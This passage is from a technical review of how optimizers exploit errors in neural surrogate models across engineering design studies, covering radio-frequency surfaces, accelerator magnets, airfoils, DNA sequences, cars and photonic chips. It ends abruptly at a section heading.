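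A few studies measure the gap throughout the search. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* compares predictions with solver results at every iteration of a search for patterned surfaces that filter radio waves. *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) does the same for stretches of DNA. Others check only at the end. *Multiobjective optimization of the dynamic aperture for SLS 2.0 using surrogate models* (Kranjčević, Riemann and colleagues, 2020) compares the two only for the last generation of designs, and *ShapeBench* re-simulates only finished airfoils.

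### A swarm search with a solver check at every iteration

A frequency-selective surface is a sheet that transmits some radio frequencies and reflects others. It repeats one small tile, whose metal pattern determines which frequencies pass. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, the tile is 5.4 mm wide and has 18 × 18 pixels, each either metal or empty. Symmetry leaves 45 free pixels, so there are about 35 trillion possible tiles. Simulating 10,000 random tiles took the researchers about two months. They trained a network on 8,000 of them, and the network's average test error was between 0.02 and 0.03.

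The search had two targets, a band-stop profile that blocks a band of frequencies between 20 and 30 GHz and a band-pass profile that transmits one. Performance is measured by a tile's distance from the target, which is the average absolute difference between its transmission and the target profile, so lower is better. The gap is the distance the solver calculates minus the predicted distance. A run succeeds if the solver's distance is below 0.1. Most random tiles are about 0.3 from the band-stop target, but many are only about 0.1 from the band-pass target, so the band-pass target is much easier to reach.

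The researchers used a particle swarm, in which a group of tiles changes together over 30 iterations. Each member of the swarm, or particle, keeps a record of the best tile it has visited, and the whole swarm shares the best tile that any particle has visited. "Best" here means best according to the surrogate. Each pixel is 0 or 1 and has a velocity V, which the algorithm updates as follows:

V ← wV + c₁r₁(own best − current) + c₂r₂(shared best − current)

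Here w, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. The pixel's next value is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3V)), so every tile tends to copy pixels from its own best and the shared best.

The researchers ran this search 100 times for each target. After each run, they ran the solver on the shared best tile from every iteration. The predicted distance fell quickly and settled below 0.05 in most runs, while the distance the solver calculated was much higher. Only 10% of the band-stop runs and none of the band-pass runs produced a tile that met the target.

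These figures give a lower limit for the gap. No shared best tile in any band-pass run came within 0.1 of the target according to the solver, yet in most runs the surrogate predicted less than 0.05 by the end. The gap in those runs was therefore more than 0.05. The surrogate's average error on the tile's transmission must be at least as large as the gap, so it was roughly twice the average test error or more. (The comparison is approximate because the test error also covers reflection.)

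The gap widened while predictions were improving quickly, then levelled off. The shared best changes only when a particle finds a tile with a better prediction, so once predictions stop improving, the solver checks the same tile at every iteration and the gap must stay constant. The flat part is therefore not evidence that more optimization pressure does no harm.

Surprisingly, the gap was larger for the easier band-pass target. The study suggests that the surrogate is biased towards predicting band-pass responses because they are common in its training data. This is plausible because networks tend to predict the average for designs they can't distinguish, and a typical response here resembles the target.

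### What changed when the swarm stopped sharing its best design

The researchers suspected that a single wrong prediction could mislead the whole swarm. Suppose one particle visits a tile with a predicted distance of 0.03 and a true distance of 0.3. Later, another particle finds a tile with a predicted distance of 0.06 and a true distance of 0.07. The second tile meets the target, but its predicted distance is higher, so the first tile remains the shared best and the swarm keeps moving towards it.

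To test this, they removed the shared best from the velocity formula, so that each particle followed only its own record. They also tried replacing the surrogate's predictions with other guides:

| What guides the swarm | Band-stop runs that succeeded | Band-pass runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, own bests only | 28% | 99% |
| Disagreement among ten networks, own bests only | 24% | 99% |
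| Violation of a physical law, own bests only | 23% | 96% |
| Solver on every tile, own bests only | 79% | 100% |

Removing the shared best also changed which tiles the solver checked, so the rise from 0% to 99% is weaker evidence than it seems that the shared best caused the failures. With a shared best, the solver checks the tile with the best prediction from all iterations so far, which is often the same tile as before. Without one, it checks the tile with the best prediction in the current iteration. This selects less strongly each time, but the solver usually checks more distinct tiles, and a run succeeds if any of them meets the target.

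Extra checks help most on the band-pass task, where many random tiles are already close to the target. If one random tile in seven met the target, 30 random tiles would include at least one success 99% of the time. The study doesn't report the fraction, but a 99% success rate alone doesn't show that the surrogate selected tiles well.

In the runs behind the disagreement and physical violation rows, the swarm moved towards tiles where the surrogate's predictions were unreliable, regardless of how good the tiles were. The surrogate only picked one tile per iteration for the solver to check. Outcomes in both rows were statistically indistinguishable from those of the swarm that followed the surrogate's predictions, so following the predictions added little. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a varied supply of tiles and up to 30 solver checks per run. A fairer test of the shared best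 would check the same number of distinct tiles from both versions of the search.

The graphs for the versions without a shared best also can't show a turning point, because they plot the best solver result so far, which can never get worse. In this study, only the search with a shared best has a published curve of predicted and true performance for the same designs.

The band-stop results are more informative because good tiles are rare. Using the surrogate in place of the solver cut the success rate from 79% to 28%, even with the extra checks. To recover some of this loss, the researchers put a limited number of solver runs inside the search. They used two measures of uncertainty to guide it. One was the disagreement among ten networks trained from different random starting points. The other came from the physics of a thin surface, where the electromagnetic field must be continuous from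 one side to the other. This requires

real part of transmission = 1 + real part of reflection

imaginary part of transmission = imaginary part of reflection

The network predicts all four numbers separately, so its predictions can break these equations. A large violation is a sign that something is wrong. On test tiles, the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and the two measures did about equally well.

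In the combined search, the swarm moves towards uncertain tiles for the first ten iterations, while the solver evaluates one tile per iteration. Over the next 20 iterations, the particles move towards tiles the solver has already evaluated, and more strongly towards those closer to the target. If the solver's best result doesn't improve for two iterations, the particles go back to exploring uncertain tiles until it does.

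The success rate on the band-stop target rose to 52% with the ten networks and to 45% with the physical law, although the abstract gives more than 50% for the physical law. All band-pass runs succeeded. A run with the physical law took 158 seconds on average, compared with 1,419 seconds when the solver evaluated every tile. The study didn't test feeding solver results back without an uncertainty measure, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the measure and how much from the solver.

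### An accelerator search that went wrong by generation 1,000

Kranjčević and colleagues found the same problem in 2020 with a much longer search and many more final checks. They were designing an upgrade to the Swiss Light Source, a ring in which circulating electrons produce X-rays. Stronger focusing magnets make the X-rays brighter but shrink the dynamic aperture, the region within which particles stay on stable paths. The search had seven variables, five of them magnet strengths. A tracking program followed particles for 500 turns around the ring and calculated five measures of performance. Three were the loss of aperture at three particle energies, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1.

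The team ran a tracking program on 30,000 random designs and trained a network on 70% of them. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the better designs, then ran for 1,000 generations of 10,000 designs, using only the network to evaluate them. The search took an hour on one processor core. When the team ran the tracking program on the entire last generation, the predicted loss was generally much smaller than the true loss for all three aperture measures.

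The search had still greatly improved the designs. At the central energy, the aperture loss reached about 0.8 among random test designs but stayed below 0.031 for every design in the last generation. However, none of the 10,000 designs beat an existing one that a physicist had worked out by hand. That design had a loss of 0.011 at the highest energy, and the search never got below 0.012.

Small errors mattered here because the good designs were close together. A surrogate can look accurate over a range of 0.8 and still be useless for ranking designs that differ by 0.01. As a search converges, the differences between the remaining candidates shrink, so even a gap that has stopped growing can largely determine which one is chosen.

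The team then tried retraining the network during the search, starting with 10,000 random designs and adding 5,000 tracked designs from generation 50 and another 5,000 from generation 500. Predictions for generation 1,000 became much more accurate, and the designs improved too.

| Method | Designs tracked for training | Final designs that beat the handmade one |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 30,000 | 0 |
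| Retrained twice | 20,000 | 148 |
| Retrained twice | 10,000 | 368 |
| Retrained twice | 5,000 | 87 |

With retraining, 5,000 tracked designs were more useful than 30,000 random ones. The random designs still mattered, because a network trained only on designs from the current generation did poorly in preliminary tests. The number of successful designs didn't rise consistently with the amount of data, which suggests that chance had a large effect on these counts.

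For comparison, the team also ran a genetic algorithm that used the tracking program throughout. After 48 hours and 829 generations, it had 31 designs that beat the handmade one, fewer than the retrained search's 148. But each generation contained only about 300 designs, so its success rate was about 10%, compared with 1.5% for the retrained search. The retrained search took about 12 hours, including tracking all 10,000 final designs.

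The team checked the search without retraining only at generation 1,000, so the results don't show when its predictions went wrong or whether an earlier generation was better. The retrained search did track thousands of designs at generations 50 and 500, but the paper doesn't report how those results compared with the predictions made at the time, which would have shown the gap at two more points in the search.

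### When optimized airfoils stay close to the truth

The gap isn't always large at the end of a search, even with the same surrogate. *ShapeBench* includes two airfoil tasks, each with 18 shape variables, that use a network called NeuralFoil as the surrogate and XFOIL, an established airfoil program, as the truth.

In the multi-point task, the optimizer minimizes a weighted average of drag at six fixed amounts of lift. For the best designs from four of the benchmark's five optimization methods, the drag values from NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by at most 0.50%. The largest difference, 2.67%, must therefore be for the design from Bayesian optimization, which also had by far the highest drag. The five designs ranked in the same order by either tool's drag values.

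In the single-point task, the optimizer maximized the ratio of lift to drag at one angle and speed. Four methods produced designs with predicted ratios between 255 and 364. A gradient method then used NeuralFoil to refine each design, which brought all four predicted ratios to about 360. XFOIL calculated a ratio of about 327 for the refined designs, so the surrogate overestimated the ratio by about 33, or 9% of the prediction.

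One of the benchmark's two reasons for the larger gap is that dividing by a small drag magnifies errors. This explains only part of the gap, because the low drag errors reported for NeuralFoil in ordinary flow are already percentages of the drag. NeuralFoil overestimated the lift-to-drag ratio by 9%, so its percentage errors in lift and drag must add up to about 9%, and at least one of them must have been unusually large for this airfoil.

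The other reason is that the single-point search ends at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. NeuralFoil outputs a confidence score with each prediction, and on this task the thin, strongly curved airfoils with the highest predicted ratios also have the lowest confidence. Both tasks therefore require a confidence above 0.90 and limit thickness and other properties. The 9% gap was measured with these limits in place. Without them, the single-point search reaches predicted ratios of 400 to 700 for shapes that make no aerodynamic sense.

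The form of the multi-point task probably also helps. Lift is fixed, so the search can exploit only errors in drag, and it must do so with one airfoil at six operating conditions. If the drag errors at those conditions were independent and equally large, averaging them would reduce the typical error by a factor of about 2.4. That isn't enough to reduce 9% to 0.50%, so the location of the best design must also matter. The best multi-point airfoil has only moderate curvature, which presumably puts it further inside the region where NeuralFoil is reliable.

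The agreement between optimizers is weaker evidence than it looks because, after refinement, all four single-point airfoils were almost identical, as were the best four in the multi-point task. *ShapeBench* therefore measured roughly one distinct gap on the single-point task and two on the multi-point task. Running XFOIL on the single-point designs before refinement would have shown how the gap changes as the predicted ratio rises from 255 to 364.

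The search also exploited NeuralFoil's error on a constraint, the limit on the airfoil's pitching moment (its tendency to rotate nose-down). NeuralFoil was off by 0.003 to 0.005 at that limit, so some airfoils that met it in NeuralFoil failed it in XFOIL. The refinement step therefore used a stricter limit of −0.125 instead of −0.133.

Two other tasks in *ShapeBench* may have much larger gaps, though nobody has measured them. When four optimizers used a surrogate to minimize the drag of a car, all four reached a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065 and the same strange shape, with its rear end sunk almost to the ground. Thirteen of the 20 design variables were at the limits of their allowed ranges, and narrowing those ranges pushed even more variables to their limits. No solver is available for this task, so the only evidence that the surrogate is wrong is that the car is implausible.

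The other task was a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous surface. Minimizing skin friction produced a design with no obvious problems. Minimizing total drag with the same surrogate produced a stubby aircraft about as wide as it was long, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the reference design. After the researchers ruled out stubby shapes, the optimizers found another implausible design, with other variables at their limits. Whether a search exploits a surrogate therefore depends on the objective as well as the surrogate.

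The car task also shows why the number of steps predicts the gap poorly. Bayesian optimization needed about 1,000 evaluations to reach the final car, while a gradient method called L-BFGS-B needed about 10,000. Both ended with the same design, and therefore the same gap.

### A sudden split in a DNA search

Yang and colleagues published curves for two kinds of search, and true performance eventually fell in both. They were designing short stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. Laboratories can measure the activity of many sequences at once, but testing each new sequence from a search would be slow, so Yang and colleagues trained a reference network on all the measured data and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained a separate surrogate on a random half of the data after removing the most active sequences.

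The reference network resembles the gold reward model used in language-model experiments, and it has the same limitation. It shares an architecture with the surrogate, which was trained on a subset of the reference network's training data. The two therefore probably share some errors, which the measured gap doesn't include. A laboratory test could reveal a larger gap.

In a single reinforcement learning run on yeast DNA, the surrogate's scores and the reference scores rose together for about 80 iterations. Then the surrogate's score jumped and kept climbing, while the reference score rose briefly and then declined. Yang and colleagues conclude that the search had found a sequence that only appeared to be good and continued in that direction.

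This is very different from the radio-surface search, where the gap opened early. It looks more like the rare large errors discussed earlier, where predictions are reliable until the search finds a flaw. If so, a check at iteration 70 would have been reassuring but would not have helped predict what happened at iteration 80. This is only one run, though, and in another run on the same surrogate the gap might open earlier or never.

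The other curves come from gradient ascent on sequences for K562, a human blood cell line. Gradient ascent needs values that can change gradually, but each position in DNA must be one of four letters. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each position four probabilities that add up to 1 and adjusted them in the direction that raised the surrogate's score. At each step they also converted the probabilities into an actual sequence. They scored both the probabilities and the sequence with both networks, which matters because the probabilities describe a blend of letters that can't exist as DNA.

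They repeated this with surrogates trained on sequences below the 95th, 80th and 60th percentiles of activity. Each surrogate's predictions rose throughout. With the 95th-percentile surrogate, the scores of the actual sequences rose sharply and then dropped. With the 60th-percentile surrogate, the reference network's scores for the blended sequences also rose sharply and then dropped. In both cases, most of the benefit came early.

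The gap may have been negative for much of this search. The surrogate's training data contained no highly active sequences, and its predictions levelled off far below the reference network's scores. It could therefore underestimate a sequence and still lead the search in the wrong direction. An engineer who watched only for overestimates would have missed the decline. The search makes progress only when a step that raises the prediction also raises true performance, which is why the gradient derivation depends on the slope of the error and not on its value.

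Yang and colleagues expected gradient ascent to exploit the surrogate and produce poor sequences. They describe the results as surprisingly good, but the scores in their tables are mixed. With the 60th-percentile surrogate, gradient ascent scored highest of six methods for liver cells (0.59), second-lowest for K562 (0.52) and lowest for neural cells (0.48). These scores are averages over the best 16 of 256 sequences, as judged by the reference network. This final selection raises the scores, and the surrogate couldn't have made it.

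Both descriptions are fair in a sense, because gradient ascent did well compared with the surrogate's training data but badly compared with most other ways of searching the same surrogate. The training data contained only sequences with activity below about 0.40, so even a score of 0.48 is higher than any in that data. The median of the better half of the designed sequences, a stricter statistic, was also above 0.40 for all three cell types. Yang and colleagues say they don't know why gradient ascent didn't fail more severely.

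The other methods provide a further test, because Yang and colleagues ran them with the reference network as the guide as well as with the surrogates. These are the reference network's scores for K562, again for the best 16 sequences:

| Search method | Guided by the reference network | Guided by the 95th-percentile surrogate | Guided by the 60th-percentile surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEX | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
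| TACO | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| AdaLead | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| CMA-ES | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

PEX and AdaLead mutate promising sequences, CMA-ES draws candidates from a distribution it keeps adjusting, and TACO is the study's own reinforcement learning method. PEX was the best method when it could use the reference network and the worst with the 60th-percentile surrogate, while CMA-ES went from worst to best. We would expect this reversal if the most effective optimizer is also the best at finding a surrogate's errors.

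The other two cell types support only part of that explanation. PEX lost ground in both, but for neural cells TACO was about as strong as PEX under the reference network and still scored highest of these five methods with the 60th-percentile surrogate. TACO starts from a language model trained on natural DNA and gets extra reward for including patterns known to increase activity, so it doesn't rely on the surrogate alone. The starting sequences also differed between the first column and the others, so the exact losses are hard to interpret.

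## How does the gap change as designs move away from the training data?

A design's distance from the training data, unlike the number of search steps, limits how large the gap can be. If a surrogate predicts one car's drag correctly, and neither the true drag nor the predicted drag can change much between that car and a similar one, the prediction for the similar car can't be far off.

To turn this into a bound, let x₀ be the training design nearest to x, and let d be the distance between them. Suppose that true performance changes by at most L_T per unit of distance and the prediction by at most L_S. The gap at x splits into three parts:

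S(x) − T(x) = [S(x) − S(x₀)] + [S(x₀) − T(x₀)] + [T(x₀) − T(x)]

The change in the prediction is at most L_S × d, and the change in the truth is at most L_T × d. The remaining bracket is the surrogate's error on a training design. If that error is zero, then

gap ≤ (L_S + L_T) × d

The gap can therefore grow at most in proportion to distance. This holds for every design, including one that a search picked because the surrogate overestimated it.

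The bound is loose for the straight-line surrogate from section 2, which was fitted to data between 0 and 1. The surrogate's slope is 0.9, and the true function's slope stays between -1 and 1 from x = 1 to x = 10, so the bound grows by 1.9 per unit of x beyond x = 1. At x = 3 the bound is 3.8 and the actual gap is 0.6; at x = 10 they are 17.1 and 9.

In practice, L_T is the hard part to estimate. An engineer can calculate the surrogate's slopes quickly but needs the solver to find the true slopes. The steepest change between any two training designs gives only a lower bound on L_T, and true performance could change far more steeply if the wing stalls somewhere between two of them.

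### Why the bound is loose in many dimensions

One reason is that data become sparse. Leibovici and colleagues trained their car surrogate on 400 designs with six parameters. If those designs were spread uniformly at random and each parameter ran from 0 to 1, a typical new design would be about 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. Halving that distance would take 2⁶ = 64 times as many designs, or 25,600 simulations of about 48 hours each. With the 18 shape variables of the airfoils in section 3, halving the distance would take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many designs.

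The other reason is that the bound assumes every unit of distance goes in the worst possible direction for both the surrogate and the truth. A random move in n dimensions is mostly perpendicular to the error's gradient, so it typically changes the error by only the gradient's length divided by √n per unit of distance. A gradient search is different because it follows the surrogate's gradient, which includes the error's gradient.

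We can compare the three using the example from section 2, in which the truth has a gradient of length 1 and the error has a perpendicular gradient of length 0.5. The surrogate's gradient then has length 1.118. These are the changes per unit of distance:

| Dimensions | Bound on the gap | Gap when following the surrogate's gradient | Typical change in error for a random move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
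| 288 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.029 |
| 2,048 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.011 |

Even in six dimensions, the bound is more than nine times the gap the search produces. The comparison between the last two columns matters more for engineers. Errors at random designs would give a fair idea of how quickly the gap can grow during a search in six dimensions, but would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 20 in 2,048 dimensions. Random moves also lower the error as often as they raise it, while the search in this example always widens the gap.

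### What counts as distance

So far "distance" has meant the straight-line distance between designs in parameter space, which depends on the units of the parameters. In the car dataset, body length varies by 400 mm and the length of the rear slant by 171 mm. Leibovici and colleagues rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make drag equally sensitive to all of them.

A design halfway between two training examples may be impossible to make, even though it is close to both. Song and colleagues, who design on-chip inductors, note that several different coils can produce the same electrical response. A network trained to predict one coil from a response tends to return the average of those coils, which might have a fractional number of turns. When the researchers simulated the predicted coils, a plain network had an error of 12.9%, compared with 2.7% for a network that outputs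 a range of possible coils with probabilities.

For shapes that aren't defined by a short list of parameters, researchers can compare surfaces. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) compares two cars by their Chamfer distance. It samples 1,024 points on each car and averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other car. For 48 validation cars, the median distance to the closest of 436 training cars was 0.0183 body lengths. However, two random samples of 1,024 points from the same car-sized box would be about 0.02 body lengths apart. Most of the measured distance is therefore probably sampling noise, and the measure may be too coarse to rank cars from the same dataset by their distance from the training data.

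Even a precise measure of distance between shapes can flag harmless changes and miss those that cause a surrogate's serious errors. *AeroZoo* (2026), a benchmark of simulated flows, withholds whole categories of problem from training and measures how much the error rises. Withholding blob-like shapes or mechanical parts left the average error of two surrogates nearly unchanged. Withholding flows with a Reynolds number of at least a million, which tend to involve high speeds or large objects, multiplied the error by 1.8 for one surrogate and 1.3 for the other. The serious failures came from new enclosures around the flow and new layouts of boundary conditions, which specify how the flow behaves at its edges.

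A design can also move away from the training data by changing its own operating conditions. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) optimizes an aircraft's shape together with its manoeuvres, so a new shape may fly at speeds and angles that the old one never reached. The study keeps its search near the data by requiring a high validity score at all the conditions the planned manoeuvres reach, not only at a fixed set.

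A surrogate's error also depends on whether the training designs surround the new design. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) trains surrogates on families of shapes that vary by a single number, leaving out one shape at a time. When the missing shape lay between others, neither the study's surrogate nor a simpler baseline had an error above 5.59%. When it lay at the end of the range, the baseline's errors were 2.3 to 38.3 times larger and reached 375% for pressure. Distance to the nearest training shape would not always reveal this added risk, because in one family the shapes are evenly spaced and that distance is the same at the end as in the middle.

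### A car search with six dimensions

The car search from section 1 is a favourable case for surrogates because it started from the best suitable car in a 500-car dataset and kept each parameter between its smallest and largest values in that dataset. Leibovici and colleagues repeated the search for nine minimum volumes. Two of these led to the same car, so there were eight distinct designs to check in CFD.

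| Minimum volume (litres) | Predicted drag | CFD drag | Gap as share of CFD drag | True improvement over best dataset car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | 0.1566 | 0.1586 | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| 90 | 0.1649 | 0.1685 | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1817 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| 110 | 0.2004 | 0.2026 | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| 120 | 0.2196 | 0.2241 | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| 130 | 0.2393 | 0.2371 | −1.0% | 10.7% |
| 140 | 0.2586 | 0.2637 | 2.0% | 11.2% |
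| 150 | 0.2790 | 0.2840 | 1.8% | 4.4% |

The surrogate overestimated the performance of seven of the eight cars, as we would expect after selection, but the average gap was only 1.2%. Every car also beat the best comparable car in the dataset by more than its own gap. The car with the largest improvement had one of the smallest gaps, so moving well beyond the best known performance did not by itself make the surrogate unreliable.

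These results don't give a growth rate, because Leibovici and colleagues don't report how far each optimized car is from its nearest training example. A car can stay in the box and still be far from any training example, since a six-dimensional box has 64 corners and 400 designs could easily leave many of them empty. The small gaps suggest that drag varies smoothly enough across this family of simple bodies for sparse data to suffice.

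### A car search with 2,048 dimensions

*Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* gives the search much more freedom. A generative model encodes each car as 256 vectors of eight numbers and can turn any such code into a shape. Most codes don't produce a sensible car. Those that do lie on a thin, curved region of the 2,048-dimensional space, called the shape manifold. The paper calls leaving this region manifold drift.

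The researchers simulated 1,036 cars, used 836 for training and optimized 100 of the others, comparing six search methods. Ordinary gradient descent changes the code to lower the predicted drag, with a penalty on straight-line distance from the starting code. The other five use a generative model to steer the search towards plausible cars. The paper's own method alternates between 20 gradient steps and a correction, which adds noise to the code and then uses the generative model to remove it.

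To measure drift, the researchers rendered each car from ten angles and passed the images through an image-recognition network. They compared the features of the optimized cars with those of a reference set of ordinary cars, first when the predicted drag had fallen by 10% and again at 30%. At 30%, they also simulated 20 cars per method in OpenFOAM, a CFD program.

| Search method | Distance from ordinary cars at 10% | Distance at 30% | Average error in drag coefficient at 30% |
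|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-corrected (the paper's own) | 62 | 89 | 0.041 |
| SGO | 78 | 108 | 0.045 |
| Gradient descent | 85 | 106 | 0.048 |
| ICTM | 75 | 102 | 0.049 |
| Flow matching guidance | 83 | 100 | 0.052 |
| D-Flow | 72 | 109 | 0.061 |

All six methods moved further from ordinary cars as the target became more demanding. The paper's own method stayed closest and had the smallest error, while D-Flow ended furthest away and had the largest. The authors suggest that staying near the manifold keeps the surrogate accurate. The other four methods don't fit this pattern well. SGO, for example, drifted almost as far as D-Flow but had the second-smallest error. The correlation between distance and error is 0.61 across all six methods but 0.21 without the paper's own, and six averages are too few to show whether there is a trend.

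The true drag reductions, measured with CFD, were 20.98% for ICTM, 20.63% for flow matching guidance, 19.27% for SGO and 17.35% for the flow-corrected search, against a predicted 30%. The flow-corrected search stayed closest to ordinary cars and had the smallest average error, yet its gap of 12.65 percentage points was the largest of these four.

Both results can be true because the average error ignores sign, while in the average drag reduction, cars that did better than predicted offset cars that did worse. The reduction also depends on how accurate the surrogate was for the starting car. Failed simulations may also have affected the comparison, because OpenFOAM could not process some badly distorted cars, which left no true drag to include for them.

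The mismatch between pressure drag and total drag, noted in section 1, is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If the search left friction unchanged, friction would have to be 42% of the starting drag for a 30% reduction in pressure drag to become a 17.35% reduction in total drag. The paper ignores friction when training the surrogate, on the grounds that it is negligible for cars.

The competing methods achieved lower drag by smoothing cars into blobs or absorbing the wheels into the body. CFD confirms that such shapes have less drag, so the surrogate was partly right about them. But the objective rewarded only low drag and did not require a working car. Measuring a design's distance from ordinary cars can therefore help detect a useless design even when the gap between predicted and true drag is small.

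A simpler test with chairs separates drift from surrogate error. The researchers reduced the chairs' volume by 70%, which required no surrogate because volume can be computed directly from the shape. When 256 numbers described each chair, gradient descent ended at a distance of 47 from ordinary chairs, compared with 41 for the flow-corrected search. With 2,048 numbers, the distances were 88 and 32. Gradient descent drifted much further in the larger space even though there were no prediction errors to exploit. Its penalty on straight-line distance didn't prevent this, presumably because a short move in the wrong direction is enough to leave a thin manifold.

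### Designs that only the surrogate approves of

The failure was more obvious in an older study of optical chips. In *Inverse Design of Unitary Transmission Matrices in Silicon Photonic Coupled Waveguide Arrays*, Radford, Wiecha and colleagues (2024) passed light through three parallel silicon channels covered by a film with 288 pixels. A laser can switch each pixel, and the pattern determines how light from each input divides among the outputs. The researchers trained a network on 42,812 patterns, half of them mirror images of the other half, then used its gradients to find patterns for new targets.

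When they optimized the pixels directly, the search routinely ended at patterns that the network predicted to be excellent but the simulator showed to be poor. They reported that this happened "in a remarkably reproducible manner". The network was especially inaccurate for patterns with many more switched pixels than its training examples, or with pixels in tight clusters.

They then restricted the search to patterns that a second network, trained to imitate the dataset, could generate. They also simulated 2,000 of the resulting designs, added them to the training data, retrained both networks and repeated this twice more. This raised the average fidelity, a score that equals 1 when the simulated output matches the target amplitudes exactly, from about 0.86 to 0.92. Adding a small share of random patterns to the training data raised it to 0.935. Adding many made the results worse, because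 most random patterns do nothing useful and the search is unlikely to go near them.

The number of switched pixels roughly measures how far a design is from the training data. Training patterns averaged 41 switched pixels, while the designs for 1,000 new targets averaged 104 and had up to 225. Fidelity varied much more above about 50 pixels, but most designs still worked well. Nearly every design with a fidelity below 0.85 had a large prediction error, and excluding those designs raised the average fidelity only to 0.94.

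The distance bound sets a limit on the surrogate's error that rises with distance from the training data, but a design far from the data can still have a small error. For the optical chips, distance predicted the spread of the results better than it predicted the result for any one pattern, as the bound would lead us to expect.

The "optimization illusion" that Song and colleagues describe for inductors is the same failure. They say it occurs outside the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of the quality factor (how little energy the coil loses) across frequencies have nearly the same shape, but the peak has shifted enough to miss the target. The error averaged over all frequencies could still be small.

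The researchers therefore measured distance by performance as well as by geometry. Coils with randomly chosen dimensions tend to have common responses, which leaves few examples near the extremes that designers want. To fill half of the dataset, the researchers searched for coils whose predicted responses were as far as possible from any already in the data, then simulated them. Two coils with similar dimensions can respond very differently near a resonance, and this method treats them as far apart.

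### Does distance still predict error after a search?

Engineers usually calibrate a warning signal on test designs that an optimizer did not choose. The calculation for 2,048 dimensions suggests that this calibration can fail on designs that an optimizer would choose. Flynn's models of a simulator's error, described in section 1, failed on such designs even though they used more information than a single distance, so a distance alone may well do no better.

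*Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026) tests a distance-based signal of surrogate error during a search. The search optimizes a structure that bends in a flow, which requires a solver that simulates the flow and the structure together. The surrogate interpolates between nearby designs that the solver has already evaluated. A Gaussian process predicts the surrogate's error from errors measured at other designs, and its predictions become less certain further from those designs. If the predicted error is low enough, the search accepts the surrogate's result and skips the solver.

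When the researchers let the surrogate use more neighbours early in the search, some of those neighbours were further away, and its measured errors generally increased. But the search also accepted some results whose true error exceeded the allowed limit, and this could happen even where solved designs were close together and the Gaussian process's uncertainty was therefore low. In one case, the true error rose about twentyfold over a distance in which the predicted error changed by less than a factor of two.

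This mistake arose because the Gaussian process assumes errors vary at a similar rate everywhere. The distance bound has the same weakness if an engineer estimates L_S and L_T where the flow changes gradually and then applies them where it changes abruptly. A small distance from the training data is evidence of a small gap only if the nearby data would have revealed such a change.

*Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar, 2025) advises engineers to monitor distance from the training data during a search and to compare predictions with the solver periodically. The solver checks can reveal that the surrogate's gradient is leading the search in the wrong direction while the distance still looks acceptable. They also show whether the surrogate is overestimating or underestimating performance, which distance cannot show.

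## Does proposing more candidates widen the gap or narrow it?

Proposing more candidates widens the gap if the engineer picks the winner by surrogate score, and narrows it if the engineer picks by solver result. Many design searches combine the two. The surrogate scores n designs, and the engineer runs the solver on the T highest-scoring ones and keeps the design with the best result. Raising n selects more strongly for designs that the surrogate overrates, but the engineer can catch more of these errors by raising T.

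### A shortlist of ten

In this example, the surrogate from section 2 scores either 1,000 or 1,000,000 random designs. Its errors are normally distributed, independent of true performance, and half as large as the spread in true performance. The engineer then either accepts the design with the highest score or runs the solver on the top 10.

A design that scores s on this surrogate has an average true score of 0.8s, with a standard deviation of 0.45 around that average. Ten designs near the top therefore differ in true performance in ways that the surrogate can't see but the solver can. These are the average results:

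| Designs screened | How the winner is chosen | Predicted score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest surrogate score | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | Best solver result among the top 10 | 3.34 | 3.21 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | Highest surrogate score | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | Best solver result among the top 10 | 5.17 | 4.75 | 0.42 |

Ten solver runs remove about four fifths of the gap at 1,000 designs and three fifths at 1,000,000. They also find nearly the best design in each pool, where the best true scores average 3.24 and 4.86. With the shortlist fixed at ten, the larger pool still has the larger gap, but an engineer who chose the smaller pool for that reason would get a design whose true score is 1.54 points lower.

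The result changes if the surrogate also has the rare flaw from section 2, which adds 10 points to one design in 1,000. Among 1,000 designs, about one is overrated in this way. It takes one place on the shortlist, the solver reveals the error, and the winner's true score is still about 3.2. Among 20,000 designs, about 20 are overrated, and they almost always fill all ten places on the shortlist. The solver then picks the best of those ten, which has a true score of about 1.9.

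At 1,000,000 designs, about 1,000 are flawed, and the ten highest-scoring of these fill the shortlist, so the other 999,000 designs have no effect on the result. The winner's true score is 3.21, exactly what the engineer would get by screening 1,000 designs with a sound surrogate, and the gap is 10.13. A shortlist protects against this kind of flaw only if its size, T, is comfortably larger than the expected number of flawed designs, which is n times the flaw's frequency.

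### Measuring the best of T proposals

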